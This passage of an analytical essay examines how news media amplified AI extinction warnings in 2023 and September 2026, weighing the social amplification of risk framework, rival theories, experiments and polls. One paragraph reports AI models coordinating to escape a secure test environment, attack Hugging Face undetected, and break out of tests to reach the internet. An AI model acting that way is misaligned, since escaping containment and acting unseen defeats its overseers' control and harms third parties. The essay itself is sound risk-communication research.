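Bryce and colleagues' data end 16 months before ChatGPT appeared, but their method would suit some questions about AI. It could detect a sudden surge in coverage but might miss a gradual rise in alarm like the one that seems to have followed ChatGPT's launch. If the 17 outlets normally published 3 articles a day about extinction from AI, and a resignation produced 25 one day and 30 the next, the method would probably detect a signal event. If coverage instead rose steadily from 3 articles a day to 30 over two years, the method would remove the increase as a trend.

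It also compares risk news only with other risk news. This avoids having to decide how dangerous anything is, but it can't show whether journalists were more worried than researchers.

### The warnings of 2023

A jump in what AI could do, rather than an AI disaster, started the process. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

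Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May to speak freely about the risks of AI. On 30 May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories supplied the drama and the symbols, so reporters only had to quote them.

The available counts cover only part of this period. Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's launch, articles rose more than sixfold and the Warning frame threefold. Their data include the two months after the open letter but only the first two days of coverage of the extinction statement. Nerlich found that existential risk became a major subject in British newspapers at that point.

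Secondary effects may have included the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks. But the British government was already working on AI policy before the statement, so the warnings were at most part of the reason for the summit.

Warnings multiplied while the typical researcher's estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed the same in AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, as we would expect if the risk were being amplified. But warnings may also have increased because the danger seemed nearer, which can make it more newsworthy even if it is no more likely. Between the two surveys, researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

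### The wave of September 2026

This time there had been incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several OpenAI models had coordinated to escape a secure testing environment and attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without OpenAI noticing. AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had also broken out of tests and gained internet access.

Coxon posted his resignation on Tuesday 8 September, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), though *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates it to the 9th. Two researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of what he said (Fortune, 2026). By Wednesday the post had over 115 million views (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and Coxon had his own Wikipedia article (Gizmodo, *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour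 Has Begun*).

Television covered it the following week. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026), a piece for the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, called AI risk the "consensus top story" of the American evening newscasts. This is a critic's description of one evening, and the view counts measure interest in a post, so neither shows how many news articles the resignation produced.

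Other stations tried to weaken the signal. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) reported that the White House and critics of the technology industry questioned the motives behind the warnings. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, claimed that the industry had talked the press into hysteria. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained that the coverage left readers without enough answers. All three articles still added to the volume of coverage.

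The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) added the resignation to its public record of AI incidents. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) classes it as an AI "hazard" while acknowledging that no harm had occurred. Anyone who used such records to measure the danger of AI would be counting a warning as evidence of that danger.

Politicians responded within about two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and that a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Two later events may be ripple effects. According to headlines in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, six AI companies signed a White House accord in October, and November's midterm elections favoured candidates who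 supported regulating AI. The timing fits the framework but doesn't show that the resignation caused either event. Axios noted that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

Researchers sent the signal in both 2023 and 2026. This fits the framework, which includes scientists among its stations and doesn't assume that they pass signals on unchanged. In 1984, when Americans were anxious about contaminated food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on the pesticide ethylene dibromide in both, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol were another important source of the chemical. Part of the gap between AI news and the typical researcher's view may likewise appear before any journalist is involved. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade was at least twice the 2023 survey's median for extinction or disempowerment,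 which had no deadline, so even a reporter who quoted Hubinger perfectly would have reproduced that difference.

### Three resignations

Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with two earlier ones by safety researchers who left leading AI companies:

| Researcher | Company | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
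| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

All three people resigned "in conscience", so that motive can't explain why one post got far more attention than the others. Drama alone can't explain it either, since Sharma warned that "the world is in peril". The volume of attention can't be the explanation because it is the difference being explained.

The remaining factor is dispute. SiliconANGLE reported that hundreds of people in the industry responded to Coxon's post, some alarmed and some doubtful. But Axios wrote that the warning became far more explosive when Hubinger agreed with it. According to the 1988 paper, disagreement among experts makes people uneasy, while hearing the same claim from several sources makes them believe it. If both agreement and disagreement amplify a warning, we can't use either to predict which warnings will spread.

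Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public was ready. Opinion on data centres had turned hostile in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll opposed building them rapidly. The explanation fits the framework's idea that new signals can stir up existing fears. It also fits the order of the three posts, because Sharma's came just as opinion was turning.

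Lichtenberg also considers luck. In an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so they repeat it more. Something as trivial as the timing of a post can start one. This can happen whether the claim is true or false, so 100 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Sharma.

Views are also a poor measure of amplification, since some of the people who saw Coxon's post presumably laughed at it. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites a warning by Jamie Wardman and Ragnar Löfstedt that social media can spread a message more widely without amplifying the risk to the same degree.

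### Amplified compared with what?

Steve Rayner, an early critic, objected that the framework treats experts' description of a risk as correct and everyone else's as a distortion. The 1988 paper says there is no such thing as "true" and "distorted" risk. But it also tries to explain why people react so strongly to risks that experts consider minor, which makes little sense unless the experts' judgement is the standard. A critique published by the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, raises the question of whether amplification is supposed to make a risk louder or more dangerous.

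*The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) says that Jerry Busby, Dominic Duckett and others have answered Rayner's objection. They suggest dropping the idea of a correct level of risk and studying how groups come to hold views that others reject, and how each group explains the others' reactions. In the wave of 2026, for example, Bode attributed the alarm to the industry manipulating the press, while Bonilla blamed a media campaign to help the industry capture its regulators.

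This reply works, but it leaves the framework without a correct level of risk. The framework can therefore show that newspapers and researchers disagree, but not that newspapers exaggerate.

Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that no result could prove the framework wrong, because it calls a lot of attention to a risk amplification and little attention attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues agree in their 2022 review that it isn't a predictive theory, but defend it as a way to organise evidence and suggest hypotheses. They describe a study of the American opioid crisis in which the framework helped explain the muted public response before 2011 but couldn't show what response would have been appropriate.

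Parts of the framework can still be tested. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes research by Frewer, Miles and Marsh on genetically modified food. They found that people saw more risk as media attention increased and less as it declined. The opposite result would have counted against the framework.

AI coverage up to October 2024 is a less favourable test. The risk of extinction came with disputes among experts, drama and comparisons with nuclear war, yet Allaham and colleagues found it in only about 7% of articles about AI harms and under 3% of all AI articles. If those three conditions reliably produce heavy coverage, extinction should have appeared more often. Defenders could reasonably reply that a total for nearly three years hides short bursts. Replying instead that the media must have attenuated the risk would support the critics' point.

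### What rival theories predict

Four other theories make more specific predictions about the news:

| Theory | Prediction | Gap it explains best |
|---|---|---|
| News values | Reporters choose recent events with conflict, victims or famous people | More coverage of discrimination, and less of overreliance on AI, than researchers' worries would suggest |
| Agenda-setting | The issues that the news emphasises become the public's priorities | Differences between the public's priorities and researchers' |
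| Moral panic | Alarm rises suddenly, blames a group and exceeds the threat | Short waves of fear |
| Sociology of expectations | People with a stake in a technology make large claims about its future | Hopeful business coverage, and perhaps extinction warnings |

News values explain more of the gaps than anything else does, including the extra coverage of discrimination, which produces identifiable victims. A quarrel between Hinton and Yann LeCun is a better story than a median estimate of 5%, which helps explain why news articles can quote far higher probabilities of catastrophe than most researchers give. Fame doesn't explain everything, since Hinton's departure from Google caused no bigger stir than that of Coxon, a 27-year-old whom hardly anyone outside the field had heard of.

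Agenda-setting research goes back to a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who found that undecided voters in North Carolina tended to consider important the same issues that the news emphasized. This research mainly explains how coverage affects audiences, not why reporters choose one risk over another. Kim and Jung's results count somewhat against it, since Korean readers often commented on things the news had not emphasized, but people who comment on news sites may not be typical readers.

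Stanley Cohen developed the idea of moral panic in a 1972 book about the British reaction to fights between mods and rockers, two youth groups, at seaside resorts. Later researchers added criteria, including hostility towards a group, broad agreement about the threat and a reaction out of proportion to it. In September 2026 there was sudden concern and some hostility towards AI companies, but the White House and many commentators disputed the threat. Calling the reaction disproportionate would also require knowing the real probability of extinction. Another difference is that AI companies' own researchers raised the alarm, whereas the mods and rockers had little say in how newspapers described them.

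The sociology of expectations studies how claims about a technology's future attract money, staff and political support. It is the only one of the four that directly predicts that optimism and alarm will grow together, because both make the technology seem important. News about AI became both more positive and more negative after 2022, according to a study of technology news that Paluch summarises. The social amplification of risk framework is also consistent with this, since the 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues notes that stations can amplify a technology's benefits as well as its risks.

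The theory is less convincing about the motives of individuals. Axios reported that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher share price. Anthropic might have gained from one, since it was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But a warning that its products might kill everyone could also have deterred investors.

### Risks the news covers too little

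Overreliance on AI is the clearest case of a risk that gets less coverage than researchers' worries would suggest. The human-computer interaction domain, which includes it, accounted for about 6% of risk mentions in American news but 11% of researchers' worries. Under the framework, this would count as attenuation, and overreliance resembles the examples from 1988. It is familiar and voluntary, like smoking and driving without a seat belt, and its harm is slow, like that of smoking. According to the 2022 review, people also tend to underestimate risks that seem distant or ambiguous. The concentration of power through AI may be attenuated too, but the main news studies don't count it separately.

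A simpler explanation, based on news values, is that overreliance lacks coverage because there has been no event to report. The two explanations predict different reactions to an event. Suppose a hospital's AI system failed for a week and its doctors had lost the ability to read scans without it. If only a lack of events had kept overreliance out of the news, reporters would rush to cover the failure and the story would spread like any other medical scandal. If familiarity weakens the signal, people who use chatbots every day might read about the failure and carry on as before, and editors would soon lose interest.

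## Checking whether coverage moves the public away from researchers

News coverage that misrepresents what researchers believe misleads the public only if it changes what people think. It may not change their views, because people may skip a story, doubt it or forget it.

Experiments and panel studies can both test whether coverage moves public opinion away from researchers' views. In an experiment, investigators choose what each group reads and then compare the groups' opinions. In a panel study, investigators question the same people several times and compare the answers with the news those people probably saw. Experiments are better at establishing cause, but panel studies are closer to how people normally come across news.

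### Extinction headlines and everyday harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about the harms AI already causes. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants.

Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. The headlines were about existential threats for one group, immediate harms for another and benefits for the third. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

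| Study | Date | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | All three |

The capability question asked how likely AI was to cause a harm "or be capable of causing" it. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that people's answers might partly reflect how serious the harm was, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be.

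The next table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The team tested 69 hypotheses, and three or four would pass the usual cut-off of 0.05 by chance, so these p-values are adjusted upward.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
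| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
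| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. A change of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one point and nobody else moving. Six of the last seven changes are positive, but we would expect all seven to be negative if the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms.

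The exception deserves more attention than the article gives it. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study found no such effect. Chance would not easily explain the difference between the two results, so the studies' designs may have contributed to it. In the second study, half the participants were British, and each person rated only one of the statements about immediate harms.

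Participants in the third study thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to cause it. Researchers in the London survey also named misuse and misinformation as their main worry far more often than extinction, so these headlines didn't lead the public to rank these concerns differently from researchers. But participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally. Few people can think that extinction would be no worse than biased software, so many participants probably rated every impact as high.

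The experiments are a weaker test of distraction than they seem, because someone who rates two dangers separately can raise one rating without lowering the other. Attention is limited, so giving more to one danger can leave less for the other. Participants in the first two studies also ranked outcomes, which forces a choice, but the article's main text gives no figures for the rankings. It also gives no effect size for the perceived likelihood of extinction, the rating most comparable with researchers' estimates.

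An experiment done in a single sitting also can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, or whether it would build up or fade over a year of such headlines. Participants read what the researchers gave them, whereas people at home can ignore extinction stories or seek them out.

Critics of extinction stories often worry more about institutions than about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A newspaper could also drop a story about biased software to make room for one about extinction, which the experiments did not test because no headline had to displace another. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concludes only that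 discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### Ten months of ChatGPT news in the Netherlands

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary news reading over a longer period. They collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT, published by 11 Dutch news organisations between January and October 2023. Over the same months, they surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times. After checking for careless answers, they analysed responses from 1,212 people in the first survey and 750 in the last.

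To estimate how much ChatGPT news each person saw, the team multiplied the number of days a week they used each outlet by the number of articles it had published in the previous four weeks. Suppose an invented reader, Ms de Vries, reads *De Telegraaf* five days a week and the website NOS.nl every day, and the two outlets published 12 and 4 articles. Her exposure is:

5 × 12 + 7 × 4 = 88

The team then took the logarithm so that a few very heavy readers wouldn't dominate the results. They also multiplied by the tone of each outlet's sentences about ChatGPT to estimate exposure to favourable or unfavourable coverage. Software had labelled these sentences positive, neutral or negative.

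News exposure helped people hear of ChatGPT. Awareness rose from 56% in January and February to 88% in September and October. Among people who hadn't heard of it, the team's model predicts that 54% of those with high news exposure would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure.

But exposure to the coverage didn't detectably change what people thought of ChatGPT. Readers of more negative coverage were no more likely to expect ChatGPT to make society worse, and readers of more strongly worded coverage didn't expect it to have a larger effect. Dubèl and colleagues also found no clear sign of a moral panic. The number of articles rose and then fell, the overall tone stayed about the same, and the share of negative sentences declined.

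Averages in the paper's appendix suggest that respondents' views may have shifted early on. Between the first survey and the second, in March and April, the expected size of ChatGPT's effect on society rose from 4.83 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of how good the effect would be fell from 3.58 to 3.32, then recovered to 3.59 by the autumn. The team's models compare each answer with the same person's previous one, so the first survey is only a baseline and the reported trends leave out this early shift.

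The shift may reflect a change in who answered, because only people who had heard of ChatGPT gave an opinion, and that group grew from 56% to 73% of the sample between the two surveys. The second survey also came around the time of GPT-4's release and the open letter calling for a pause, so a brief scare that faded by autumn could explain the shift about as well.

The measure of exposure is crude too, because the team asked about reading habits only once, at the start, and doesn't know which articles people opened. Errors of this kind usually make real effects look smaller. The study did detect an effect on awareness, but it could easily have missed a modest effect on opinion. The search also excluded articles about dangerous AI that didn't mention ChatGPT. Because no panic occurred, as Dubèl and colleagues acknowledge, the study can't show whether the news would contribute to one.

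### Whole articles for and against AI

An American experiment published in the journal Science Communication in 2025 found clear effects on opinion. In May 2024, some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and others read a matching article on its risks. Both covered the same subjects, including healthcare, jobs, public safety and education. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

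Participants then rated on seven-point scales how they expected AI to affect jobs, healthcare, safety, education and quality of life. The article about benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the article about risks lowered it by 0.80. The risk article also increased support for regulation by 0.21 points and reduced trust in science's ability to solve problems by 0.22. The benefit article had no detectable effect on either.

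Some of the figures may be unreliable. The paper reports the same pair of effects (+0.24 and −0.67) for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and for whether its development should continue, so one pair may be a copying error. The team also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so the experiment compared fairly careful readers with a group that included careless ones.

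This result is compatible with the other two studies. The mock articles made a case about jobs and schools, and the questions covered the same topics. Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether headlines about one danger would change opinions about a different one. When they asked about the same danger, they too found an effect. In their first study it was 7% of the length of the scale, about the same as the effect of the benefit article and smaller than the 13% effect of the risk article.

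The amount of text probably matters. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman and coauthors, the negative message was a single sentence saying AI could "spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who saw it and 58% among people who saw no message.

Another difference is that members of the Dutch panel read a mixture of coverage. Someone who reads a worried column and then a cheerful product review may end up with the same opinion as before, even if each article briefly swayed them. The experiments show that a one-sided text can change people's opinions, but the Dutch study suggests that the ordinary mix of ChatGPT coverage in 2023 didn't change them much.

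### Which way is "away"?

Even if coverage does change opinions, it could bring the public closer to researchers. The result depends on where people start.

In the London survey, researchers and the British public picked the same three harms from a list, but the public was much less hopeful about benefits. Alarming coverage would widen the gap over benefits. But the public also thought a major AI accident or attack by 2050 was much less likely than the expert panel did, so coverage that made such an event seem more likely would bring the public closer to the panel.

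*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, at most about 10% of researchers could have thought an extremely bad outcome more likely than not. If voters meant "more likely than not", they were far more pessimistic than researchers. But "likely" doesn't specify a probability, so they may have meant something weaker.

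The same voters gave AI little priority. Only 6% named it as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without naming AI. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and named AI. Researchers' answers showed a similar gap between how likely they thought a risk was and how salient it was to them.

### Polls before and after September 2026

The wave of extinction coverage in September 2026 offers a natural test. If news coverage easily changes opinion, people should have answered the same poll questions differently before and after the wave.

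Americans' views of AI moved very little after Coxon's resignation. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans that ended on 20 September, less than two weeks after the resignation. In the poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The margin of error was three points either way, so the rise could be chance. Yet 69% said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

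Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a figure it described as "little changed" since March.

Neither of these repeated questions mentions extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found that opinions about existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups, so fear of extinction could have risen sharply without changing the results of either poll. Quinnipiac did ask about human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten" it. That figure is not directly comparable with YouGov's 2023 finding that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race, because far more people can agree that AI is a potential threat.

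YouGov's own series is a better guide because the wording stayed nearly the same. Concern about extinction was at 46% in 2023 and, as MarketingProfs reported, 36% in late 2024, which suggests that the alarm of 2023 partly wore off. YouGov (2025) found concern rising again after March 2025.

By September 2026, liberals and conservatives had diverged in a way the overall trend doesn't show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Exposure to the news alone can't easily explain this, because up to October 2024 right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones in their articles about AI harms. People may pay more attention to who gives a warning, and which politicians dismiss it, than to how often they hear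 it. The comparison spans three years, so it can't isolate the effect of one month.

Longer trends show that September wasn't the main turning point for general unease about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. The rise coincided with ChatGPT's arrival and with more worried coverage, but people were also trying the technology themselves, and the poll can't separate the effect of coverage from that of direct experience.

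Answers to other questions followed different patterns. Gallup (2026) found that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, found that 64% expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up ten points from April 2025, a worry that headlines about extinction are unlikely to have caused.

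Several polls from the autumn of 2026 show high concern, but there are no earlier answers to compare them with. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that 64% held that opinion. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly the same share said this about protecting workers, so concern about jobs was still high after three weeks of stories about extinction.

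Media coverage also had not made Americans worry more about AI acting on its own than about people misusing it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Researchers in the London survey had also put malicious use well ahead of loss of control.

The public and researchers may even agree on the pace of development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Most of the AI researchers in the survey that Sandle described also favoured a slowdown or a halt. However, the questions differed, and the researchers had been exposed to the same September news as the public, which may have influenced their answers too.
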